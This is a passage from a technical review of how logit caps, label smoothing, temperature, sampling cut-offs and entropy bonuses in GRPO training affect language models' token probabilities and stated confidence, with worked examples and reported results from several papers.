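However, the cap cannot lower the entropy of the distribution. The slope of the capping function, 30·tanh(x/30), is never greater than one, so the cap can only bring two logits closer together, which moves the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities towards one. The same follows from the paper's own explanation of temperature, in which shrinking the logits raises the minimum entropy.

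The cap can have a large effect. In the Gemma 2 experiments described earlier, the raw logits of answer labels had a median of about 42. If one label has a raw logit of 42 and another has 32, the first would be about 22,000 times as probable as the second without the cap. The cap reduces the logits to 26.56 and 23.65, which lowers the ratio to about 18.

Gemma 2 2B could become overconfident despite its logit cap. The cap permits a gap of almost 60 between logits, which is more than enough for near certainty, and training can compensate for the cap by making the raw logits larger.

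A cap could still help indirectly, for example if it made training more stable and the model learned to use a wider range of logits. Huang and colleagues support their remark by comparing Gemma 2 2B with the earlier Gemma 2B, which has no cap and changed little with smoothing. But the two models also differ in depth and in how their attention layers work. A convincing test would train the same model with and without the cap, but the paper does not report one.

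### Good averages and worse rankings

A model can have low ECE without being more confident when it is right. If Gemma 2 2B gave every answer a confidence of 54%, its ECE would be close to zero, but its confidence would not help anyone find its mistakes. Huang and colleagues report ECE and a related calibration error, neither of which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

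Results from image classifiers give reason for concern about label smoothing. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) studied systems that act on a prediction only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise refer the case to, for example, a human expert. They trained several networks from scratch, changing only the smoothing rate.

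On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, smoothing slightly reduced the error rate when the network had to classify every image. But when networks could reject predictions and at most 1% of those they accepted could be wrong, the smoothed networks could accept almost none, while the unsmoothed network could still accept a useful share.

The difference was larger when Xia and colleagues mixed in sketches, which the networks had not been trained on. They counted errors among the 9,088 most confident predictions, a tenth of the set. ResNet-50 made 168 errors without smoothing, 470 with a smoothing rate of 0.1 and 905 with a rate of 0.3. A small vision Transformer made 125, 260 and 548 errors at the same settings.

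The cause is an imbalance in training. Compared with the ordinary loss, smoothing at rate e with K classes changes the gradient on the network's top logit by:

- e(1 − 1/K) when the top prediction is right, which pushes the logit down;
- −e/K when it is wrong, which pushes the logit very slightly up.

With 1,000 classes and a rate of 0.1, these values are 0.0999 and −0.0001. Smoothing therefore lowers the network's confidence in its right answers but barely changes its confidence in its wrong answers. A perfectly fitted network would avoid this problem, because smoothing would turn each true probability p into 0.9p + 0.0001 and keep the probabilities in the same order, but real networks fit some examples better than others.

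Xia and colleagues also found a fix that needs no retraining. In smoothed networks, wrong predictions had higher top logits than right predictions with the same probability. Dividing each logit by a measure of the logits' overall size therefore ranks likely mistakes lower. With this change, smoothed networks ranked their predictions nearly as well as unsmoothed ones, for which the change made little difference.

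The evidence for text is limited. Xia and colleagues tested one small network of an older type that classified film reviews as positive or negative. At a smoothing rate of 0.6, far above the usual 0.1, smoothing reduced the network's total errors but worsened its ranking. No published study appears to have measured the effect in a fine-tuned chat model, where smoothing acts on a whole vocabulary and training starts from a pretrained model.

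### From token probabilities to stated confidence

All these results concern the probabilities a model gives to its answers. No one appears to have published an experiment in which they fine-tuned a model with label smoothing and then asked it how confident it was. Huang and colleagues mention stated confidence in the multilingual work, but say only that researchers do not yet understand how far it reflects a model's real confidence.

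One possible effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the tuning data include stated confidences, each whole number from 0 to 100 is a single token, and the correct next token in one example is "95". With a vocabulary of 128,000 and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target gives:

- about 90% to "95";
- about 1 in 1.3 million to each of the other 100 numbers, or 0.008% to all of them together;
- almost 10% to the tokens that are not numbers in this range.

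The wrong numbers therefore get less than 1 in 10,000 in total. If a model matched this target exactly, the numbers drawn over many samples would average 94.996, or 0.004 if the correct token were "0". The floor would hardly change the stated confidence and would not stop the model from saying that something is impossible.

A model that matched the target would write something other than a number about one time in ten. This would be a formatting error, not a sign of doubt. It wouldn't happen if the software removed unlikely tokens or always chose the most probable one, because "95" would still be much more probable than any other token.

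Uniform smoothing has so little effect here because it gives the wrong tokens "94" and "banana" the same target probability. *ConfTuner* trains stated confidence with a loss that accounts for what the numbers mean. After a correct answer, for example, the loss is much lower for "90" than for "10".

Smoothing could still affect stated confidence indirectly, because it changes parameters throughout the network. The direction is hard to predict, since a stated number reflects more than the answer's probability. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that, in a Gemma model, internal activity just after the answer predicted the stated confidence better than the answer's token probabilities alone. A smoothed model might give its answers less probability and still write "95%", or it might learn to state lower confidence.

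Gemma 2 2B would be a good model for testing whether smoothing affects stated confidence, because smoothing changed its answer probabilities so much. Researchers could fine-tune it on the same data with and without smoothing, then prompt both versions for their confidence in each answer. They could include claims that cannot be true, to see whether the smoothed version gives 0% less often.

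## Temperature and cut-offs when text is sampled

Unlike label smoothing, which is applied during training, temperature and sampling cut-offs adjust the probabilities of a finished model. Whoever runs the software can change these settings between requests. They don't alter what the model has learned, but they affect which tokens appear in its answers, including the tokens that state its confidence.

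### How temperature works

Temperature is a positive number T. The software divides every logit by it before applying softmax:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Sampling at temperature T raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, the ratio is 4 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares it to 16 to 1, which gives 94% and 6%. A temperature of 2 takes its square root, 2 to 1, which gives 67% and 33%.

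Softmax gives every token a positive probability at any finite temperature above zero, but in practice rounding can turn a very small probability into zero. At a temperature of 0.1, for example, a logit gap of 20 becomes 200, and exp(−200) is about 10⁻⁸⁷, too small for the usual 32-bit number format, so the computer stores a zero. Temperature does not change the order of the tokens, because dividing two logits by the same positive number leaves the larger one larger. Software treats a temperature of exactly 0 as an instruction to pick the most probable token every time, a method called greedy decoding.

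High temperatures have a dramatic effect on a large vocabulary. Take again the example of 128,000 tokens in which one has a logit 20 points above all the others:

| Temperature | Top token | All other tokens together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | practically 100% | 5 in 10 trillion |
| 1 | 99.97% | 0.026% |
| 1.5 | 83% | 17% |
| 2 | 15% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 2% | 98% |

Real distributions don't have such a flat tail, but the example shows why text becomes incoherent at high temperatures. The model still ranks the right token first at a temperature of 2.5, but the software almost never draws it.

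### Fitting a temperature and drawing with one

Researchers also use temperature to correct a model's confidence after training, without sampling any text. In this method, called temperature scaling, they take questions with known answers and find the T that gives the lowest average loss, −log p, on the correct answers. They then use that T to recalculate the model's confidence on new questions.

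On multiple-choice questions, researchers usually apply the temperature T to the answer options alone, so that the rest of the vocabulary can't take up most of the probability. If one of four options has a logit 4 points above each of the others, its probability is 95% at a temperature of 1 and 62% at 2.5. A temperature too high for generating text can therefore still be a sensible correction to a confidence score.

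Temperature scaling never changes which option has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. But it can change which of two questions the model seems more confident about. Suppose a model gives the options of one question 55%, 15%, 15% and 15%, and those of another 50%, 49%, 0.5% and 0.5%. It is more confident about the first question, but at a temperature of 2 the top options get 39% and 46%, which makes it more confident about the second. AUROC can therefore change slightly.

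A service that reports token probabilities may not report the ones it used to sample the text. Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025) point out in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* that OpenAI's interface and vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, typically calculate log-probabilities from the raw logits, which amounts to a temperature of 1. In the two-token example, a user who set the temperature to 0.5 would get the less likely token 6% of the time but see its probability reported as 20%. This suits Moslonka and colleagues because their measure of a model's uncertainty then doesn't depend on the user's settings. Anyone who wants to know how often an answer will appear has to recalculate the probabilities with the settings used.

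### Calibration before and after preference training

Temperature scaling became important for chat models because of preference training, in which developers train a model to favour the answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's choices and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model.

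In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested models from the AI company Anthropic before and after RLHF. The largest models were well calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions before RLHF, but their calibration looked very poor afterward. A single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three different tests, which suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened the probabilities without scrambling them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

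Two years later, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity*, wrote that the correction usually required a temperature above 2, which might make the output too random. Stated confidence avoided this problem for some models. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports that GPT-4's stated probabilities were much better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after temperature scaling.

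Preference training still harmed calibration in newer open models. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, measured expected calibration errors (ECE) of 0.14 to 0.20 after such training and attributed them to what they call preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a faithful model would split its probability between the two in the same proportion, but preference training tends to push the preferred answer's share far higher. Xiao and colleagues argue that this effect carries over to exam questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one option whether or not it is right.

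To remedy this, they fine-tuned the models on questions from the relevant field, which lowered ECE to between 0.02 and 0.07. But a later paper by several of the same researchers, *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that this method left ECE at about 0.24 on all four models tested, even when the training and test questions came from the same collection.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether a temperature fitted on one kind of data works on another. They evaluated four preference-trained models on a mixture of school science, medical and general exam questions. They fitted the temperature either on data resembling the test questions or on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses.

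| Model | ECE, no correction | ECE, fitted on Alpaca | ECE, fitted on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

Temperature scaling worked well for all four models with matching data, but with Alpaca it made two of them worse than no correction. A single value of 2.5 worked in three tests in 2022, but these results make that look more like luck than a general rule.

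Jin and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model with a separate temperature and shift for every token in the vocabulary, chosen to keep entropy high. When they trained on Alpaca, this gave ECEs of 0.04 to 0.11 on the exam questions, but Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%.

Temperature is a single number, so it can correct a whole distribution only crudely. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) measured how far the outputs of Qwen3 models were from a target distribution, with zero meaning a perfect match. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the distance was 0.32 at a temperature of 1 and 0.25 at 3, but fine-tuning cut it to between 0.12 and 0.14. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did better at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, so whether to raise or lower the temperature depends on the model.

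### The words a cut-off tries to remove

People who sample text usually worry that the software will occasionally draw a token from the long tail of bad ones, which is the opposite of the worry when correcting confidence. Lowering the temperature makes such draws rarer, and a sampling cut-off prevents them by setting the smallest probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest.

Hewitt and colleagues justify cut-offs with the mixture described earlier, P = λP* + (1 − λ)Q, where P* is the true distribution and Q is nearly uniform. A cut-off is then meant to remove words that have probability only because of Q.

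The mixture shows where to cut. Suppose Q gives no word more than (1 + δ)/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary and δ is small. A word that can't occur has P* = 0, so all of its probability comes from Q:

P(word) ≤ (1 − λ)(1 + δ)/V

If λ is never below some value close to one, any word whose probability is above an absolute threshold must be possible. With λ at least 0.8 and a vocabulary of 128,000 words, that threshold is the 1.6 in a million given earlier.

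A second threshold depends on how open the context is. Hewitt and colleagues assume that smoothing is weaker where many words could follow, as after "The", because the model has seen a great many examples of such contexts. They choose the amount of smoothing so that

1 − λ = V · α · exp(−h) / (1 + δ)

where h is the entropy of the true distribution in nats and α is a constant. Putting this into the first formula cancels V and δ and leaves

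P(word) ≤ α · exp(−h)

The term exp(−h) is the probability each word would have in a uniform distribution with the same entropy. With 1,000 equally likely words, it is 0.001. The rule therefore removes a word only if it is also improbable relative to its competitors. Hewitt and colleagues call the assumption behind this rule "probably the most tenuous" one they make.

### Five cut-off rules

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens in every context. If k is 50, it keeps 50 tokens after "The capital of France is", where one or two would be enough, and only 50 after "The", where thousands would be reasonable.

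Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p, often 0.9 or 0.95, and removes the rest. It adapts to the context but can remove good words. When a document begins with "Donald", GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 96%, so top-p at 0.95 removes all other continuations. After "My name", the word "is" also gets 96%, which rules out "was". With p at 0.95, a word with a probability of nearly 5% can be removed, although that is about 2,500 times the probability it would have if all words in a 50,000-word vocabulary were equally likely.

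Hewitt and colleagues proposed epsilon sampling, which applies the absolute threshold by keeping every token with a probability above a fixed value ε. A threshold of 0.0003 lets several other words follow "My name". But no more than 1/ε tokens can have a probability above ε, so a threshold of 0.0009 keeps at most 1,111 tokens, whereas top-p kept over ten thousand after "The".

Eta sampling, their preferred rule, sets the probability cut-off at the lower of ε and α·exp(−h), where α is the square root of ε and h is the entropy of the model's own distribution. At ε = 0.0009, the second value is lower once the entropy exceeds that of about 33 equally likely words. Human readers found long documents produced with eta sampling more plausible than those produced with top-p.

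Min-p sampling, a newer method, keeps a token if its probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold is 6% when the top token has a probability of 60%, and 0.1% when the top token has only 1%. At a temperature of 1, this keeps every token whose logit is within 2.3 points of the highest. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) describes min-p as an answer to a weakness of top-p, which still admits improbable tokens when the temperature is high. Min-p does no better with "Donald", because every alternative to "Trump" is far below the threshold of 9.6%, a tenth of the 96% for "Trump".

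All of these rules cut much more than the theory allows. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the absolute threshold would be about 4 in a million, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest a value of ε more than 200 times as high. Tokens with probabilities between these two values may well be possible. Removing them gives up some variety for safety, so a token's absence after a cut-off isn't evidence that the model treated it as impossible.

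### Sampling as an optimisation problem

The rules look like a collection of tricks, but Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, derive most of the common ones from a single problem. At each step, the software chooses a distribution q over the tokens that maximises

Σᵢ qᵢ·zᵢ − T·Ω(q)

The sum is larger when q puts more probability on tokens with high logits. Ω is a penalty on the shape of the distribution, and T sets its weight. The software may also restrict q to a permitted set of tokens.

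When T is zero, there is no penalty, and the best choice is to put all the probability on the top token, which is greedy decoding. If Ω is the negative entropy, Σᵢ qᵢ·ln qᵢ, the solution is softmax at temperature T. Top-k and top-p keep this penalty but restrict which tokens can receive probability.

The approach also explains when exact zeros occur. At the best distribution, every token with a positive probability has the same value of zᵢ − T·Ω′(qᵢ), where Ω′ is the slope of the penalty, and no token with zero probability has a higher value. The slope of q·ln q is ln q + 1, which falls to minus infinity as q approaches zero. A token at zero would then have an infinitely high value, so the best distribution gives every token some probability. The penalty ½Σᵢ qᵢ² has a slope of zero at q = 0, so tokens with low logits can stay at zero, and the resulting distribution is sparsemax. An entropy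 term therefore creates a floor by itself, and exact zeros require either a different penalty or a rule that excludes tokens outright.

Ji and colleagues used the framework to design a rule for sampling several answers to the same problem. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the rule raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math from 53.0% to 71.6% at a temperature of 0.9, while top-k reached 56.2%.

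### Why long outputs drift

The case for cut-offs is strongest in long texts, where sampling is bound to produce a very unlikely token eventually and the model then has to continue from it.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) study this in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, using entropy calibration, which is unrelated to whether the text is true. A model is entropy calibrated if the average entropy of its next-word distributions while it writes equals its average loss on human text. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next word, and the loss measures how uncertain it should be. If entropy is too high, the text tends to become incoherent, and if it is too low, the text repeats itself.

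The tests used base models (models without instruction tuning) with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. On human text, the loss per token stayed flat or fell slightly from beginning to end. In the models' own text, entropy rose from each stretch to the next.

The explanation is a feedback loop. In training, a model always continues text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own output. An odd token makes that output less like the training text, so the model's next distributions are flatter and another odd token is more likely.

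Making models larger mostly doesn't fix this, and Cao and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/iᵃ, and a text goes wrong once it contains a token that appeared only once in training. With m tokens of training data, the chance of this at each step is proportional to m^(1/a − 1). For computer code, a is about 1.5, and ten times as much data cuts the chance by more than half. For stories, a is about 1.1, and the same increase cuts it by only a fifth, because more data always brings more rare words.

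The measurements roughly fitted this. Calibration improved moderately with size on code and very little on ordinary text. At the rate predicted for stories, reducing the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. This helps explain why people use similar cut-offs for large and small models.

Lowering the temperature to between 0.8 and 0.95 reduced entropy but raised the loss on human text, which means the model covered less of what people write. A cut-off does even worse by this measure, because the loss is infinite if a human text contains a single token that the rule excludes. Instruction tuning also reduced entropy and raised the loss on human text, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy.

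Cao and colleagues prove that software could, in principle, calibrate entropy without raising the loss. Their procedure lowers the probability of each candidate token according to how much entropy would follow if it were chosen, but it is too slow to run. Ahmed and Singh have since built a practical version that looks a limited number of steps ahead and checks only a few candidates. It beat top-k, top-p and min-p on creative writing, summarising and mathematics problems.

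### The effect on a stated confidence

The same settings apply when a model generates a number for its confidence. Suppose a model has just answered a question, and each confidence number it could generate next is a single token. The probabilities in the top row are invented, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| Setting | 95 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 0 | Mean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
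| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 62% | 25% | 8% | 3% | 2% | 89.6 |
| Min-p of 0.1 | 65.3% | 26.3% | 8.4% | 0% | 0% | 92.4 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84.6% | 13.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.09% | 93.9 |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95 |
| Temperature 2 | 41.8% | 26.5% | 15.0% | 9.2% | 7.5% | 81.1 |

Min-p sets the threshold at a tenth of 62%, or 6.2%, which keeps "80" and removes "60" and "0". With no cut-off, the model would report 60% or less in about 50 of a thousand conversations. It would do so in about three at a temperature of 0.5, and in none under min-p. The model and the correctness of its answer are the same in all three cases.

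In this case the cut-off removes the only report that the answer can't be right. For a claim the model usually rejects, it would instead remove reports of higher confidence. If "0" had a probability of 80%, "1" had 15% and "50" had 5%, the mean report would be 2.65%. A min-p of 0.1 would remove "50" and lower the mean to 0.16%. Cut-offs and low temperatures make the model's most likely report even more likely, whether that report is near certainty or flat denial.

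Stated confidence can be steadier in real models than in the example. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. They asked it 296 questions, ten times each at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2. Up to a temperature of about 1.6, its average stated confidence stayed near 50% and its accuracy near 37%. Its answers became more varied as the temperature rose, and the share that agreed with the most common answer to the same question fell from 66% to 30%.

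The average stated confidence may have held steady partly because it was near the middle of the scale, where a flatter distribution adds high reports as well as low ones. In the invented example, nearly all the other possible reports are below 95, so a flatter distribution would mostly add low ones. The experiment shows that repeated answers can disagree more while average stated confidence stays the same.

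Temperature also had little effect on confidence expressed in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) raised the temperature to its maximum and found that models still preferred phrases that strengthen a claim to phrases that hedge it. This is consistent with the mathematics, because raising the temperature narrows the gap between two tokens but can't reverse their order. In *Don't Think Twice!*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) had models judge how confident experts were in statements about the climate. Repeated runs at a temperature of 1 mostly gave the same label, so rare dissenting reports may be rarer in practice than in the table.

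### Averaging over the digits

Software with access to the token probabilities can calculate the mean report directly instead of sampling a single report. In the example, this mean is 89.6, and it includes the doubtful reports in proportion to their probability.

*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compares sampled choices with the underlying token probabilities in a simulated shopping study. A language model chose between brands of nappies 1,000 times at each of several temperatures. At a temperature of 1, the sampled choices and the token probabilities had almost the same average, but the choices varied far more from run to run than the probabilities did.

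Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) applied the idea to stated confidence in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. They started from the observation that models use very few numbers to state their confidence. When Qwen3-32B judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, it stated only eight different confidences, all between 60% and 98%, and it stated exactly 95% more than half the time. Users who want to accept only the surer answers therefore have few thresholds to choose from. To reach 98% accuracy, a user had to reject 39.7% of the model's judgements, because the next lower threshold was slightly too lenient.

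Qwen3 writes numbers one digit at a time, so Merdjanovska and colleagues average over each digit:

confidence = Σ 10d · P(first digit is d) + Σ d · P(second digit is d)

Both sums run over d from 0 to 9. The second digit's probabilities depend on the first digit, and most services report them only for the first digit actually drawn. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept this as an approximation because the first digit matters most. In the invented example, the exact mean is 89.6, and the method gives 90.1 if the model writes a 9 first and 86.5 if it writes an 8.

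On the film reviews, averaging produced 630 different confidence values in place of eight, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting only 28.1% of the judgements. These are Qwen3-32B's averages over four classification tasks:

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number as written | 0.235 | 0.661 | 1.7 |
| Average of several sampled numbers | 0.238 | 0.678 | 6.8 |
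| Average over digit tokens | 0.234 | 0.670 | 1.7 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.283 | 0.623 | 1.0 |

The ranking improved slightly, and calibration barely improved. The less likely digits carry some information about whether an answer is right, but a model that is overconfident in the number it writes is about as overconfident in the average.

Averaging is inaccurate at both ends of the scale. The formula assumes two digits, so a model about to write "100" would get a score near 10, and one about to write "5" would get about 50. Software can treat those cases separately, but it can't fix the effect of softmax, which gives every digit some probability. A model can write "0" to mean that something is impossible, but an average over all the numbers it might have written is always above zero, so a floor under token probabilities becomes a floor under the reported confidence. For example,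 if "0" has a probability of 99.9% and "50" has the remaining 0.1%, the average is 0.05%.

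## Entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning

An entropy bonus rewards a model during reinforcement learning for spreading its probability over more tokens. Developers add one because this training otherwise tends to concentrate almost all the probability on a few tokens. Temperature and cut-offs are applied later and change the probabilities of a finished model.

### Learning from answers that software can check

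In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes responses to questions and software checks the final answers. A right answer usually earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Training gives the model no correct solutions to imitate, so it learns only from the scores of its own attempts.

The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to each question, and the software converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how the response did relative to its group:

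advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025; not the Jin and colleagues study of temperature scaling) used groups of 16 responses to each question. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If 15 are right, the advantages are 0.26 and −3.87. If all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

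Every token in a response gets the same advantage, even if it had nothing to do with the result. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. GRPO clips these changes by comparing each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the response. With the usual limits, once a rewarded token's probability has risen by 20%, or a penalised token's has fallen by 20%, GRPO stops pushing it further in that direction until the model writes new responses.

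### Why the probability concentrates

Consider a single choice between several options. Leaving out clipping and scaling, the average push on an option's logit is pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where pᵢ is its probability, rᵢ its reward and r̄ the average reward. Suppose a model can finish a calculation with two equally good phrasings, A at 48% and B at 32%, or with a mistake at 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so the pushes are:

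- +0.096 for A;
- +0.064 for B;
- −0.16 for the mistake.

A's lead in probability over B grows, even though both earn the same reward, because the model writes A more often. Over many rounds, the model can end up writing almost nothing but A.

Without an entropy term, a model that splits its probability between two correct responses earns as much reward as one that puts it all on a single correct response. The claim by Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, that any optimum in this case puts all the probability on one correct response is therefore too strong. But the reward does not oppose this concentration. It also depends only on correctness, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out, so a confident mistake and a hesitant one both earn zero.

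Researchers call the result entropy collapse. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, on about 17,000 problems. GRPO with four updates per batch lowered its average entropy per token from 0.37 to 0.02. If these figures are in nats, as is usual, 0.37 is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities of 88% and 12%, and 0.02 is the entropy when the probabilities are 99.7% and 0.3%.

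They traced the collapse to the rewarded tokens. Entropy ended even lower, at 0.015, when they left out every token with a negative advantage, but at 0.88 when they left out every token with a positive one. A negative advantage mostly moves probability from likely tokens to the others, because the likely tokens are the ones the model tends to write.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, saw the same pattern in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose token probabilities moved close to 100% in both right and wrong responses. The effect also appears outside mathematics. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) applied GRPO to general instructions, using a reward model instead of a checker, and the distribution over the first token of the response became more concentrated.

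### How the bonus works

An entropy bonus adds a term to the quantity that training maximises:

expected reward + α · H

H is the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions, and α is a coefficient that the developer chooses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the entropy bonus: a learner that becomes nearly deterministic too early keeps reinforcing its first choices even if better ones exist.

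Entropy plays the same part here as in the optimisation problem for sampling: its slope grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, so the optimum gives every option some probability. For a one-step choice, the optimum is:

pᵢ ∝ exp(rᵢ/α)

This is softmax with rewards in place of logits and α in place of temperature. The resulting floor can be very low. With two options whose rewards differ by 1, the worse one has a probability of 27% when α is 1 and about 0.005% when α is 0.1. When α is 0.001, the probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵, which rounds to zero in 64-bit floating point.

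The unbounded slope at zero probability also gives less protection during training than it seems to, because training adjusts logits rather than probabilities. The bonus pushes a token's logit in proportion to p(−ln p − H), where p is the token's probability and H is the entropy of the distribution. For a token with a probability of 2 in a billion, this is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. So although an entropy bonus rules out zero probability at the optimum, a token that has already become very rare recovers extremely slowly.

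A small entropy coefficient has much more effect where the choice of token hardly changes the reward, so a bonus too weak to make wrong answers likely can still fill a response with odd wording. If two wordings earn the same reward, any positive coefficient favours a 50–50 split. Suppose instead that a clumsy word lowers the expected reward by 0.002. At a coefficient of 0.002, the optimal policy gives that word exp(−1), or 37%, of the probability of the best word. If a thousand such words are available, together they get 99.7% of the probability.

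### The pull of the starting model

Many versions of GRPO include a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π/q) over the trained model's responses, where π is a response's probability under the trained model and q its probability under the starting model. With a penalty weight of β, the optimum for a whole response y, which Ni and colleagues use in their analysis of GRPO, is:

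π(y) ∝ q(y) · exp(reward/β)

The entropy bonus is the special case in which q is uniform. For any q, training multiplies the odds of a right response against a wrong one by exp(1/β) and leaves the ratio between two equally rewarded responses unchanged. Because the exponential is positive, a response with positive probability under q never reaches zero, while one with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

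At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 22,000. If right answers have a total probability of 1% in the starting model, they rise to 99.6% at the optimum, and a wrong answer that started at 10% falls to 0.045%. If right answers start at one in a million, they reach only 2.2%.

Zhou and colleagues describe the penalty as acting "mainly as a floor", since it pulls reduced probabilities back up. By their formula, if a token's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, the penalty pushes its log probability upward with a weight of 9β. However, the software calculates this only for tokens in responses the model has written. A token with a probability of one in a billion almost never appears in them, so in practice the floor is weakest for tokens with probabilities closest to zero. Some developers, including Jin and colleagues, leave the penalty out.

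### Four coefficients on one model

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four entropy bonus coefficients to see how entropy relates to confidence. One coefficient was negative, which rewarded low entropy to encourage collapse.

| Coefficient | Entropy during training | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | Collapsed further than without a bonus | Highest |
| 0 | Collapsed | Second highest |
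| 0.001 | Collapsed less | Third highest |
| 0.002 | Rose continuously in later stages | Lowest |

Confidence was measured as the average log probability of the tokens in a response. Before training, right responses generally had higher confidence than wrong ones. After GRPO without an entropy bonus, confidence was higher for both and the gap was narrower. The negative entropy coefficient made both changes larger, and the positive coefficients made them smaller.

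The order is consistent and in the direction the theory predicts. But the comparison doesn't show how badly calibrated each model was, and Jin and colleagues did not report ECE for these runs. Some increase in confidence was justified, because accuracy also rose during training, from 20% to about 44% on the five mathematics tests with plain GRPO and one update per batch.

The gap also narrows partly because the log probabilities move closer to zero. Suppose correct responses have an average log probability of −0.30 and incorrect ones −0.40, and training shrinks every value to a tenth of its size. The averages become −0.03 and −0.04, and the gap falls from 0.10 to 0.01. But the responses stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change.

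Jin and colleagues repeated part of the work with an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. GRPO again raised the probabilities of right and wrong responses and brought them closer together. Leaving out the tokens with positive advantages kept the gap wider than ordinary GRPO did, although both average probabilities still rose. These results support the link between concentration and overconfidence in a second model, but the researchers did not vary the entropy coefficient in this comparison.

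### Holding entropy near a target

The jump from 0.001 to 0.002 shows how sensitive training is to a fixed coefficient. In the training runs described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), entropy still collapsed with a small bonus, while a large one made the model spread its probability so widely that it produced noise. The pressure towards collapse changes during training, so no constant can balance it throughout. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), entropy rose sharply partway through training with a constant coefficient, and the model began to repeat its reasoning without scoring any better.

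Adaptive regularisation applies the bonus only when entropy is below a threshold δ. At each training step:

- if entropy is below δ, the software adds the bonus with the current coefficient, then raises the coefficient slightly for the next step;
- otherwise it adds no bonus and lowers the coefficient slightly.

Changing the clipping limits can also keep entropy up. Under the usual upper limit of 20%, a rewarded token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one batch before training stops raising it. Increasing the limit to 28% lets rare tokens grow faster. If a token reached the limit in each of ten batches, its probability would grow about 12-fold instead of 6-fold. Tightening the lower limit from 20% to 12% also helps, because training stops lowering the probability of penalised tokens sooner.

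These results from Jin and colleagues are for runs with four updates per batch. Accuracy is the average over 64 responses to each question on five mathematics tests. The last column gives the share of questions with at least one correct response among the 64.

| Method | Final entropy | Accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Adaptive bonus, threshold 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.0% | 72.1% |
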